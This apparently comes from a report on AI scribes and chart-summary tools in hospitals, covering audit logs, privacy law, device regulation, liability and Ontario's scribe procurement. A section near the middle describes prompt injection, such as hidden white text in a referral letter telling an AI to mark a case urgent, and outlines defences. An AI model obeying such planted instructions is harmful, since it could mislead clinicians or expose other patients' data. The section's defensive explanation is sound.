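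An investigator can learn more from **saved inputs and drafts**. Comparing the draft with the signed note shows what changed, and the edit log shows who changed it. The record system may not control chat tools, but if a chat tool keeps its own log, the investigator can search it for sentences that match the patient's note. This won't work if the clinician used a personal account or heavily rewrote the output.

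Fixed versions prevent some unannounced changes, but suppliers eventually withdraw old models. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's cloud listed it until September. An investigation that began in October might have found no supported copy on either service. It is technically possible to do better: one hosting company, Replicate, identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents and keeps old versions available. A hospital that runs an open model on its own servers can keep a copy of the weights, but it then has to maintain the model itself and weigh the benefits of newer models against those of a stable one.

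### Linking summaries to their sources

A summary can also list the sources of its statements so that readers can trace them. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, tested this with patients admitted for heart failure at Mass General Brigham in Boston. They used a fixed, off-the-shelf version of GPT-4o from May 2024 at a temperature of 0.

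The system used a list, based on physicians' expertise, of what a doctor needs to know about a patient's heart failure, such as past heart procedures, medication and how well the heart pumps. GPT-4o first extracted this information from selected notes, and the software stored each item with the type and date of the note it came from. GPT-4o then combined the items into a summary, pointed out conflicts between notes and listed the references at the end.

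Eight physicians each answered 19 questions about eight patients, using the full record for every patient and the summary for about half.

| Result | Record only | Record and summary |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per patient | 10.3 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| Correct answers | 88.1% | 86.7% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Physicians who used the summary for more of the questions tended to finish faster, though easier charts could partly explain this. All eight said they would likely use such summaries in practice.

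The physicians valued the references, but they had to scroll to the bottom of the summary to see them. Some asked for links that would show the source when they hovered over a statement. The references also pointed to a whole note instead of the relevant passage, so a physician might still have to read several pages to check one sentence.

When physicians had a summary, they answered 69.5% of questions from it without opening the record. Their accuracy didn't suffer, so they may have had good reason to trust it. But they usually didn't check the summary against its sources, and the study didn't test whether the references helped anyone find an error.

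References are also much less useful for omissions. Physicians relied on the summary alone for 82.7% of questions about heart procedures, but only 27.6% of questions about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common group of heart drugs. Verma and colleagues suggest that it is easier to confirm something in a summary than to trust that an item missing from the summary is also missing from the record.

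Showing the exact source passage would save readers time, but models vary in how reliably they quote. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini scored between 35% and 39% for verbatim quotation over three identical runs, while GPT-5 mini scored between 98% and 100%. Software can check whether a quotation appears in the source, and should do so before showing the link. Even an exact quotation may come from an inaccurate transcript or an earlier model's draft, so the source passage needs its own provenance tag.

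### Evidence and privacy

A complete log would hold a second copy of some of the most sensitive material in the hospital. A scribe's recording can include jokes, family arguments and details that a doctor would choose to leave out of a note. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* points out that recordings also capture information about relatives and friends who never consented. Patients' lawyers or regulators might request the recordings, and it is often unclear whether they are part of the official record.

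Deleting recordings quickly protects patients' privacy and can protect a doctor from embarrassing evidence, but it may leave a patient unable to prove that the note is wrong. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* supports using accurate, time-stamped transcripts to audit care, which would require hospitals to keep at least some of them. Privacy law limits what a hospital can keep and for how long.

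The conflict is less severe for chart summaries because the source documents are already in the patient's record. Instead of full copies, the log can store each document's identifier and version, along with a hash, a short code calculated from the text that changes if the text does. The hospital would also need to keep the prompt, the model version and the original draft, and make sure the record system preserves old versions of edited notes. For the pneumonia patient, this would be enough to show whether the day-three note reached the model.

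When a model works as a scribe, the recording may be the only evidence of what the patient said. A hospital could keep all recordings for a short period, then keep only those from disputed visits and a random sample for audit, with strict limits on access. The length of that period matters because a wrongly recorded allergy may go unnoticed until the next prescription, months after the visit.

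## What happens to the patient data the model reads?

The software around an off-the-shelf model may keep copies of a patient's chart in chat histories, logs, search indexes and backups. Who holds those copies depends on where the model runs and what the hospital's contracts allow. The model itself doesn't retain the chart after it finishes a summary, because processing a request doesn't change its weights.

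### From the record to the model and back

A typical cloud product would handle the pneumonia patient's discharge summary like this:

1. The record system sends her notes, medication list and test results to the product's server. An ambient scribe would send a recording.
2. The server selects the relevant text and adds the prompt. If the product uses retrieval, it may also store chunks of her notes in a searchable index.
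3. The server sends everything to the company that hosts the model. This may be neither the company that sells the product nor the one that developed the model.
4. The model generates a draft, and the server returns it to the record system for the doctor to edit.

Encryption protects the text as it travels between these computers and while it is on their disks. But an ordinary language model can't work on encrypted text, so the host has to decrypt it first. A supplier that advertises encryption "in transit and at rest" may therefore still be able to read the notes.

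Each company may also keep prompts and drafts for a while to fix faults or detect misuse. A hospital should ask how long each copy lasts, because deleting a conversation from the screen may leave it in a log or backup. Very short retention also has a drawback, since an investigator may later need the original draft.

If a supplier keeps the text, it could later use it to train a model, which might then memorise parts of it.

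### The contract with the supplier

HIPAA applies to "covered entities", which include hospitals, most clinics and health insurers. The US health department's *Summary of the HIPAA Privacy Rule* explains who is covered. A company that handles protected health information for a covered entity is a business associate, and the two must sign a business associate agreement.

This applies to a cloud company even if it stores only encrypted data and has no key, according to *OCR addresses business associate concerns for cloud services*, a summary of HHS guidance by the law firm McDonald Hopkins. It also applies to subcontractors that handle the data. In the example above, the hospital needs an agreement with the product's maker, which needs one with the company hosting the model.

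Hunton, another law firm, explains that the agreement must set out how the supplier may use and disclose the information, and must require the supplier to protect the data and report problems to the hospital. The guidance dates from 2016, before hospitals used these models, but it covers any cloud company that processes patient data.

According to HHS's FAQ page *Minimum Necessary*, a contract can't authorise a supplier to use patient information in a way that would break the Privacy Rule if the hospital did it. A clause that lets a supplier train a product for other customers on identifiable charts is therefore hard to justify.

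HIPAA no longer protects patient data once it has been de-identified. If the agreement lets the supplier de-identify charts, the supplier may be able to train on the de-identified data. A promise never to train on "protected health information" wouldn't prevent this, so a hospital that objects needs an agreement that explicitly prohibits it.

### How much of the chart to send

Under HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule, a hospital must make reasonable efforts to limit the information it uses, discloses or requests to what the purpose requires. According to HHS guidance, the rule doesn't apply when healthcare providers receive or request information to treat a patient, so one hospital can send another the whole chart.

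It is less clear whether this exception covers a chart-summary tool. A software company isn't a healthcare provider, even if a doctor uses its product to treat someone. HHS still expects hospitals to limit each employee's access according to their role. The exception also doesn't cover work such as evaluating doctors' performance, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) classes as "health care operations".

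A cautious hospital would assume that the minimum-necessary rule applies. HHS would still allow it to send whole charts without case-by-case justification if its policies document why a particular purpose reasonably requires the entire record.

For the pneumonia patient, the policy might allow every note from her six-day stay and her recent medication history, but exclude decades-old counselling records. Sending too little can make the summary less safe, for instance if the policy excludes the progress note about her blood-pressure tablet. The hospital could test several selections of notes and choose the smallest one that doesn't increase major omissions.

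### Security and audit controls

HIPAA's Security Rule requires organisations to assess the risks to electronic patient information and control who can access it. It also requires audit controls, which record activity in the systems that hold the information and let staff examine that activity.

An AI tool can weaken these controls if it opens every chart through one shared software account. The log would show that the tool had opened the pneumonia patient's chart, but not which employee had asked it to. Before connecting a tool, a hospital should check that the log records the user, the patient, the documents and the time.

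HHS proposed stricter security requirements in January 2025 but hasn't finalised them. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, reports that HHS has moved its target date from May 2026 to July 2027 and now lists the rule as a long-term action. The firm suspects that HHS will adopt only some of the proposals. The existing rule applies until HHS finalises a new one (Clark Hill, *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda*, 2026).

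The proposal would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. The current rule lets an organisation use a suitable alternative if it documents why encryption isn't reasonable. The EHR Association, the trade group for companies that make record systems, argues in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that the proposal's vague wording would leave organisations guessing what compliance means. It asks HHS to cite an existing federal programme of healthcare security guidance, but that programme has published nothing new since 2024.

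HHS has finalised a separate set of changes to the Privacy Rule, which take effect on January 19, 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that organisations then have 180 days to comply, with extra time to amend some supplier contracts. They will have to answer patients' requests for their records within 15 days instead of 30, with one possible 30-day extension. A hospital that keeps scribe transcripts will have less time to find them and decide whether a request covers them.

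### Removing the patient's identity

The Code of Federal Regulations gives two routes to de-identification:

- **Safe harbor.** The hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, phone numbers, record numbers and most dates. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify the patient from what remains.
- **Expert determination.** A person with suitable statistical expertise concludes that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, and documents the methods and results.

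Safe harbor is easier to explain, but it can remove details the model needs. It reduces the dates of admission, discharge and treatment to the year. From the year alone, a model might be unable to tell whether the pneumonia patient's kidney function fell before or after the team stopped her tablet. Replacing the dates with "day 1" and "day 3" would preserve the order.

Automatic de-identification software can also delete clinical words by mistake, as it did in the UCSF emergency department notes. It can miss identifiers, especially in free text, where a sentence about a local news story might reveal who the patient is. Recordings are harder to de-identify because voice prints are one of the 18 identifiers.

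De-identification works better for testing and research than for drafting, because a discharge summary has to go back into the right patient's record. For drafting, a hospital can use pseudonymisation, which replaces names and numbers with codes and keeps the key separate. Burn and colleagues pseudonymised the Swiss discharge records they studied, even though the records never left the hospital.

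### Equivalent rules in the UK and EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its UK version treat health data as a special category. A hospital needs a legal basis for using the data and must meet an extra condition, such as providing healthcare. Its contract with a supplier serves much the same purpose as a business associate agreement.

The hospital must limit the data to what is necessary, with no general exception for treatment like the one in HIPAA. It must also assess privacy risks in advance if they are likely to be high, as they often are when it processes health data on a large scale. Neither version has a safe-harbor list, and pseudonymised records still count as personal data for anyone who can link them to the patient. British clinicians have a separate legal duty of confidentiality.

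### Where to run the model

A clinician might use the same model through a personal chatbot account or a service the hospital has contracted. The two may look almost identical on screen, but the legal protections for patient data are very different. The hospital can also run a model on its own machines.

| | Consumer chatbot account | Contracted cloud service | Hospital's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
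| Who receives the data | The chatbot company, usually with no agreement with the hospital | The supplier and its subcontractors, under agreements | The hospital, plus any contractor with access |
| Use for training | Depends on the account's terms and settings | Limited by the contract and privacy law | The hospital decides, within the law |
| Access to logs | The clinician and the company | The supplier, and the hospital if the contract provides for it | The hospital |
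| Choice of model | Often includes strong commercial models | Usually the widest choice of strong models | Open models that fit the hardware |
| Upkeep | None for the hospital | Contract reviews, integration and retesting | Hardware, security updates, specialist staff and retesting |

Pasting a chart into a consumer chatbot account will usually violate HIPAA, because the chatbot company hasn't signed a business associate agreement. Opting out of training on the chats won't fix this, because the company still receives the data.

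Running a model locally avoids sending charts to an outside host, but memory limits the choice of model. Llama 3.1 70B has about 70 billion weights, usually stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, so it needs roughly 140 gigabytes of memory. Burn and colleagues had two graphics cards with 48 gigabytes each, or 96 in total. They compressed the weights to 4 bits, which reduces the requirement to about 35 gigabytes and leaves room for the patient's text.

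Compression rounds the weights and can change the output, so a hospital should test the compressed version it plans to use. A larger model needs more hardware. The European university hospital in Yuksel's account runs Qwen3-235B on its own servers. Even at 4 bits per weight, that model would need about 118 gigabytes of memory, too much for the two Swiss cards.

Local hosting doesn't remove all the privacy risks. Someone who breaks into the hospital's network may be able to reach the model's logs, and an employee may look up a neighbour's chart. A small hospital with few security staff might be safer with a good cloud service than with a server that nobody updates.

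Good privacy protection also doesn't make a model accurate, so a hospital needs separate evidence about errors, wherever the model runs.

### Unapproved tools and the Ontario breach

In September 2024, the AI transcription tool Otter.ai joined an online meeting of liver specialists at an Ontario hospital and recorded them discussing seven patients. The hospital hadn't approved the tool, whose underlying model is undisclosed. *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the hospital from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, describes how this happened.

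A doctor who had left the hospital in June 2023 was still on the meeting's invitation list under his personal email address. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai on his own device. The tool found the meeting in his calendar, joined it without notice and afterwards emailed everyone invited a summary and a link to the transcript, which included patients' names, diagnoses and treatment.

The hospital asked all 65 people on the recipient list to delete the email. Of these, 53 confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital also told the former doctor to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he didn't reply. The commissioner's office concluded that the hospital should have contacted Otter.ai directly. The hospital sent letters to the five surviving patients in December, almost three months after the meeting.

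The hospital later blocked Otter.ai and similar tools on its network, but that probably wouldn't have prevented this breach, because the doctor no longer worked there and was using his own device. Two of the commissioner's recommendations address the cause more directly: removing departing staff from calendar invitations, and making the host approve everyone who joins a meeting where people discuss patients.

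Ontario's government has had a wider problem with unapproved tools. CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* reports that 12,000 civil servants visited about 400 AI-related websites between April and August 2025. The auditor general classed 244 of the sites as unsafe or unsecured and warned that some might keep the information staff entered and train on it. Microsoft Copilot Chat, the only approved generative AI site, accounted for 6% of use. These were government employees rather than hospital staff, but approving one tool didn't stop them from using others.

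### Consent to recording

HIPAA generally lets a hospital use a patient's information for treatment without asking each time, but other laws can also apply to recording a conversation. US federal law usually allows a recording if one participant agrees. Some states, including California, require everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, so a relative in the consulting room may also have to agree.

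In November 2025 a patient filed a proposed class action, *Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare*, against a San Diego health system that used the Abridge scribe. He alleges that it recorded his visit without his consent and that his record wrongly stated that he had agreed. A standard sentence in an AI-drafted note is poor evidence of consent. Staff could ask before the recording starts, enter the answer separately, and continue the visit unrecorded if anyone refuses.

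### Instructions hidden in records

A language model receives the prompt and the patient's documents as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where the documents begin and train the model to treat them only as information, but the model may still follow an instruction in them. Security researchers call it prompt injection when someone plants such an instruction deliberately.

Someone could add a line of white text to a referral letter, telling any AI system to describe the case as urgent. A doctor wouldn't see the line on a white page, but the software might extract it with the rest of the letter. This could also happen by accident: if a colleague wrote "leave this out of the summary" about a minor test result, the model might apply the instruction to something important.

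The possible harm depends on what the software lets the model do besides read patient data. A tool that only drafts text from one patient's chart could produce a misleading summary, while one that can also search other charts and send messages could disclose another patient's information.

A hospital can test whether the model follows instructions written into patient records by planting harmless ones in fictitious records. Filters may catch obvious malicious instructions, but they won't recognise every wording. It is safer to give the tool access only to the current patient's chart and require a person to approve any message before it goes out.

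## What does the law require before these tools are used?

A hospital can often start using an AI scribe or chart-summary tool that no regulator has checked. In Britain, the US and the EU, software counts as a medical device only if it has a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment, and regulators judge this mainly by what the maker says the product is for. A tool sold only to transcribe or summarise, for a clinician to review, can therefore fall outside the device rules. Privacy laws such as HIPAA and the law of negligence still apply.

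### Britain's line between a scribe and a device

On July 29, 2026, the MHRA published guidance for England, Scotland and Wales with nine examples of ambient voice products. (EU device rules apply in Northern Ireland.)

| What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes a consultation | No |
| Summarises a consultation | No |
| Sorts information from a consultation into fields, such as a medication list | No |
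| Suggests codes for conditions that someone named in the consultation | No |
| Drafts a discharge summary or letter from the patient's record | No |
| Summarises a consultation and offers "insights" with possible diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Summarises a consultation, with a claim that it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| Saves its own transcripts and orders tests without a clinician's review | Yes |
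| Drafts a report and suggests diagnoses from test results | Yes |

The software that drafts the pneumonia patient's discharge summary would not be a medical device, as long as a clinician reviews the draft and the maker doesn't intend the software to recommend anything new.

Two of the products in the table only summarise a conversation for a clinician, but the maker of one also claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". That claim alone makes it a medical device, because British law defines a product's purpose by its labels, instructions and promotional material. Treating the two products differently looks odd, since both would make the same mistakes. One argument for it is that doctors may rely more on a summary if the maker has told them it guides diagnosis.

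A disclaimer doesn't stop a product from being a medical device if its maker also makes medical claims for it. In the "insights" example, the maker states that the product gives no clinical suggestions, but its sales material advertises a feature that gives them, so the MHRA treats the product as a device.

Since the focus is on the maker's purpose, a general chat tool doesn't become a medical device just because a doctor asks it for a diagnosis. But the MHRA expects makers to design products that keep to their stated purpose, and to reconsider a product's status whenever they change the product.

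Devices fall into classes according to risk. Makers can declare for themselves that a class I device meets the rules, but an independent body must certify a class IIa device. Software belongs in class IIa if it provides decisive information for a diagnosis, or if its maker claims that it supports a clinician's diagnostic work. A scribe that would otherwise fall outside device regulation could therefore need independent certification because of a single claim in an advertisement.

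### What NHS organisations still have to do

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* now follows the MHRA's approach. Suppliers and hospitals must meet the NHS's clinical-safety standards whether or not a product is a medical device. Hospitals must also assess privacy risks, train staff and make sure users approve the output before anyone acts on it. They can run a pilot for up to four months, but the supplier must still follow the rules during that time.

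NHS England keeps a registry of scribe suppliers, which certify themselves. NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete and doesn't endorse any of them, so being listed is weak evidence that a product is accurate.

The heads of technology at NHS England and of the MHRA wrote to hospital boards about what to check on the day the MHRA published its guidance. Their letter, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), says contracts should let the hospital monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes, including the supplier's updates to the AI model.

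If a scribe counts as a medical device, its maker must monitor it after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA. Device law doesn't require this of the maker of a scribe that isn't a device, so the regulator depends more on hospitals to notice and report problems.

### Is a summary administrative work or part of diagnosis?

The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, objects to leaving summarising tools outside the device rules. It calls them "inference machines" because they select which information is important enough to include, and doctors then use the result to make decisions. It also notes that similar tools may face different rules because they are marketed differently. Suppliers previously needed class I registration to join the NHS registry. The college fears that without device regulation, clinicians and hospitals will bear more of the responsibility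 for errors.

techUK's *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) gives the opposing view of the technology industry's trade association. Most scribes help with paperwork and make no clinical decisions, techUK argues, so it would be disproportionate to regulate them like software that diagnoses disease from scans. It describes the earlier registration requirement as a cautious, interim measure and notes that NHS buyers can still demand device status if they want it.

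The MHRA's reasoning is closer to techUK's. The MHRA compares a scribe to software that summarises a meeting of clinical experts. The summary may be valuable for a clinical decision, but documenting the meeting isn't in itself a medical purpose. Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026), a law firm's commentary, adds that the MHRA was clarifying how it applies existing law, not changing its approach. The change the college describes was to the NHS's conditions for suppliers.

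The administrative label suits a transcript better than a chart summary, because doctors may rely on a summary without opening the record, as physicians often did in Verma and colleagues' experiment. If the pneumonia patient's summary omits the stopped tablet, her family doctor may make the same prescribing mistake as if software had recommended it. The MHRA nevertheless puts transcripts and chart summaries in the same category.

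Restoring class I registration would not have caught that omission, because makers of class I devices assess their own products. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent panel set up by the MHRA, made a similar criticism in September 2026. It found that self-declaration leaves regulators with a limited understanding of many products' risks and benefits, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The college's case is stronger for the period after sale, because device status would require makers to look for problems and report them.

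The commission recommended updating the definition of a medical device, which could change which tools count as one. It also proposed that hospitals first use new AI devices under close supervision. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to a learner driver's "L-plates". When the commission published its *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026), the government said its response would follow separately.

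England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients, opened an inquiry into hospital scribes on August 6, 2026. HSSIB says in *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* that adoption is accelerating although nobody fully understands the safety implications, and that AI incident reporting may not be good enough to reveal new risks. The investigators will look at acute hospital care for adults and ask how scribes have harmed or could harm patients, what the safety risks are, and who is considered accountable for them. They expect to report in summer 2027.

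### The US exclusions

US law defines a device in a similar way, but in 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software through the 21st Century Cures Act. Three of the exclusions could matter for clinical documentation:

- software for a hospital's administration, such as billing and scheduling;
- electronic patient records that store, transfer or display the equivalent of a paper chart, if they are part of a certified system and aren't intended to analyse the record for diagnosis or treatment;
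- decision-support software that meets four criteria.

A chart-summary tool doesn't clearly qualify for either of the first two exclusions. It doesn't do billing, and it does more than display a chart when it reduces 40 pages to one. Its maker might still argue that the tool has no medical purpose and so was never a device. If the tool also makes recommendations, the maker will probably need the third exclusion.

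FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the US device regulator interprets the third exclusion. It is guidance, so it isn't binding, and it doesn't cover the other two. To qualify, software must meet all four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a test result, a discharge summary or a clinical guideline.
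3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA lists "patient data reports and summaries (e.g., discharge papers)" among the functions that can meet the third criterion. One of its examples is software that helps a professional assemble discharge papers by gathering possible care instructions, medication needs and follow-up. The FDA's examples do not include an ambient scribe.

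The fourth criterion may be difficult to meet for a product built on an off-the-shelf general-purpose model. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, what data it relied on and whether any expected patient information is missing, but companies that sell general-purpose models usually disclose little about their training data. In one of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram remains a device partly because doctors can't see enough detail about the data behind it. A chart-summary tool that also suggested diagnoses could fail the criterion for the same reason, though the FDA accepts other ways of meeting it.

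The 2026 guidance is more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation. Such software doesn't meet the third criterion, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, software could summarise a radiologist's written findings and propose a specific diagnosis for the report, as long as a professional reviews and finalises it. If the same software analysed the scan itself, the FDA would still regulate it.

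### Does the FDA still consider urgency and automation bias?

Law firms disagree about how much the FDA's January changes reduce regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that they aren't a fundamental deregulatory shift, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls them incremental. But JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the FDA removed its discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions, which would let more software escape regulation. An article in the National Law Review instead reports that the FDA removed most of the wording about urgency from the third criterion but added new wording to the fourth.

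The guidance supports the second account. Under the fourth criterion, the FDA still considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails this criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. The FDA also warns that automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because the software didn't prompt them. Software has to meet all four criteria, so most urgent tools remain regulated even though the discussion has moved from one criterion to another.

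Some of the confusion comes from the drafting. The FDA reissued the guidance on January 29 to delete a leftover reference to urgent decisions, but several examples, including an alert for stroke or sepsis, still cite urgency for both the third and fourth criteria. This makes little practical difference, because these products would fail the fourth criterion anyway.

The FDA's concern about automation bias is also relevant to the British dispute. Both countries rely on clinician review as a central safeguard, but the FDA asks whether the clinician has enough time and information to review properly, and a doctor with 20 drafts to sign may not have enough of either.

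### Certification and state laws in the US

Hospitals can get some information about AI tools that aren't medical devices through federal certification rules for record systems. From January 2025, the rules required developers of certified systems to provide 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supplied, including its intended use, training data and test performance. A tool that only drafts notes may not count as predictive, and the requirement didn't cover every outside product that a hospital connects to its record system. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing the requirement. A hospital that wants this information should therefore ask for it in the contract.

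Some states regulate how clinicians use AI, whatever the product's federal status:

- **Texas** allows practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes if they review all records created with it to the standards of the state's medical board. They must also tell patients that they are using it. The law took effect in September 2025.
- **California** requires a disclaimer on AI-generated messages to patients about their clinical information, with instructions for reaching a human. The requirement doesn't apply if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message.
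- **Illinois** lets licensed therapists use AI to help prepare therapy notes, but they need the client's written consent if they record or transcribe the session, and they remain responsible for the output.

The Texas and California laws both rely on review by a clinician, but neither sets a minimum for how many errors that review must catch, so a doctor who edits a draft without noticing that it leaves out a tablet has still reviewed it.

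### The EU's device rules and the AI Act

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, whether software counts as a device also depends on the maker's intended purpose, and the definition explicitly includes prediction and prognosis. Software that only stores, transmits or searches records generally isn't a device. Software that creates or changes medical information may be one if it does so for a medical purpose, so it is unclear whether AI tools that write summaries qualify.

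In *Snitem* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, unsuitable drugs and excessive doses, even though it doesn't act directly on the body. A tool that lists the pneumonia patient's current tablets might therefore be outside the rules, while one that warns that a tablet could harm her kidneys would probably be a device.

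In the EU, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, so it needs an independent assessment. British rules put more software in class I, so a manufacturer could self-certify the same product in Britain.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds further duties for high-risk systems. An AI medical device is high-risk if the device rules require an independent assessment, which usually means class IIa or above. Its provider must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and design the system for human oversight and automatic logging. A hospital that uses the device must assign trained people to oversee it and must keep any logs the hospital controls for at least six months.

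For AI medical devices, these duties start on August 2, 2028. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act in force since July 2026, set that date for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. The duties start earlier, on December 2, 2027, for a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes triage of emergency patients and decisions about who is eligible for public healthcare. Ordinary note-drafting isn't on that list. The medical device rules already apply, so a maker can't wait until 2028 to get a diagnostic tool certified. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed reducing the overlap between the AI Act and the device rules, which could change some of these duties before they start.

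Under the AI Act, an organisation that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A hospital that writes prompts for an off-the-shelf chat model to recommend treatments could therefore take on legal duties it expected the supplier to have. NHS England similarly warns that hospitals may take on liability in Britain when they customise a scribe, for instance by writing new templates.

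### Who is liable for a signed error?

In England, a patient who sues after an AI error will probably sue the clinician's employer. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led legal group, published a statement on how existing law applies to harm caused by AI. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains what the statement means for clinical negligence.

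To win a claim for the kidney failure that followed the omission in her summary, the pneumonia patient would have to prove that someone was negligent and that the negligence probably caused her injury.

English courts judge negligence by the Bolam test, from a 1957 case. A doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what they did. Under *Bolitho*, a later case, that opinion must also withstand logical analysis. A doctor who signed the summary without reading it would have a weak defence. The defence would be stronger if they had read it carefully and missed the omission, especially if they had joined the ward after the team stopped the tablet. A doctor who didn't understand the tool well enough to oversee it could also be found negligent.

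Causation may be harder to prove. The family doctor might have prescribed the tablet anyway, or the patient's kidneys might have failed for another reason. Clyde & Co also warns that it may be difficult to show what the AI would have produced if the clinician had used it properly. The firm advises clinicians who consult a chatbot to record why they used it, what prompt they entered and why they agreed with the answer.

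The hospital trust is liable for its employees' negligence. It also has a duty to the patient that it can't pass on to a supplier, so it is unlikely to avoid liability by arguing that the tool was defective. It can try to recover any compensation it pays from the supplier, through the contract or a 1978 law on sharing liability. The supplier's promise to cover such losses, called an indemnity, is therefore one of the most important terms in the contract.

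A supplier could also owe a duty directly to patients. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) describes an example from the taskforce's statement, in which a company's software misreads scans. The company may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the software's output was likely to contain harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. The taskforce cites *Hollis v Dow Corning*, a 1995 Canadian case about a ruptured breast implant, on how liability can be divided between a doctor and a supplier.

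The same reasoning could apply to AI-drafted notes. A scribe company that knows reviewers miss many of its product's errors may not be able to rely entirely on the doctor's signature. The developer of the underlying model is further removed. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm caused by products built on them, but a patient's lawyer might argue that fabrication is now foreseeable.

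If nobody was negligent, the patient could try a product liability claim, which depends on showing that the product was defective. But Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 doesn't clearly cover software that isn't part of a physical product, so it might cover a scanner with built-in AI but not a chatbot. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, is reviewing the definition of a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and applies to products that come onto the market after December 9, 2026.

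Failing to use AI could be negligent too. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who, without a logical reason, doesn't use a system that is effective at finding tumours. This argument is much weaker for scribes, whose notes haven't consistently been more accurate than clinicians' own.

In the US, a doctor's liability under state malpractice law generally depends on whether they met the standard of care, and an employer is usually liable for an employee's negligence. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) reports that scribes' mistakes can be hard to detect and may lead to medical errors and lawsuits. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that doctors have responded by asking for legal protection from these mistakes. Such protection could be fair to a doctor who reviewed an AI draft carefully, but it could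 leave an injured patient with nobody to claim compensation from unless the hospital or supplier took on the liability.

Courts have decided very little about errors in AI-drafted records. NHS England describes liability for AI products in the NHS as "largely uncharted", with limited case law. One of the first US rulings on ambient scribes was about access to the recording, not liability for an error. AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a Washington judge considered exam-room audio administrative, much like a doctor's handwritten notes. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* covers a patient's legal fight for a telehealth recording and suggests that more such disputes could follow.

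If other courts follow the Washington judge, a patient may have to rely on memory to dispute an invented statement in a note the doctor has signed.

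## How should a hospital test a model before relying on it?

A hospital should test a model on its own patient records, using written rules for what counts as an error and enough notes to support any claim it makes about safety. Ontario bought AI scribes after a much weaker test.

### Ontario's test of 20 AI scribes

From April 2025, clinicians in Ontario could buy any of 20 AI scribes approved by Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency. The scribes' underlying models are undisclosed. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how the agency chose the scribes.

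Suppliers first declared that they met the basic requirements, and Supply Ontario then scored them out of 530 points. A supplier could earn 159 points (30%) for its presence in Ontario, but only 20 (4%) for the accuracy of its notes. Passing required 371 points, and a product could pass with zero for accuracy. The approved products averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

For the accuracy test, every supplier received recordings of the same two simulated consultations. The suppliers produced the notes on their own and signed a statement that they hadn't edited them. The auditor points out that a supplier could have run each recording several times. If a product makes a serious error in 30% of its attempts, five independent attempts would include at least one note without a serious error 99.8% of the time.

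Medical professionals compared the notes with the recordings and found inaccuracies in the notes of all 20 approved products. Notes from 12 products listed the wrong drugs, and notes from nine contained fabrications, such as a statement that there were "no masses found". Seventeen products missed key details about the patient's mental health, but only six did so in both tests.

Later accounts differ because they use different figures from the last pair. Canadian Healthcare Technology reports 17 products with missing details, while the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), an account of a meeting where the auditor spoke, reports 30%, or six of 20.

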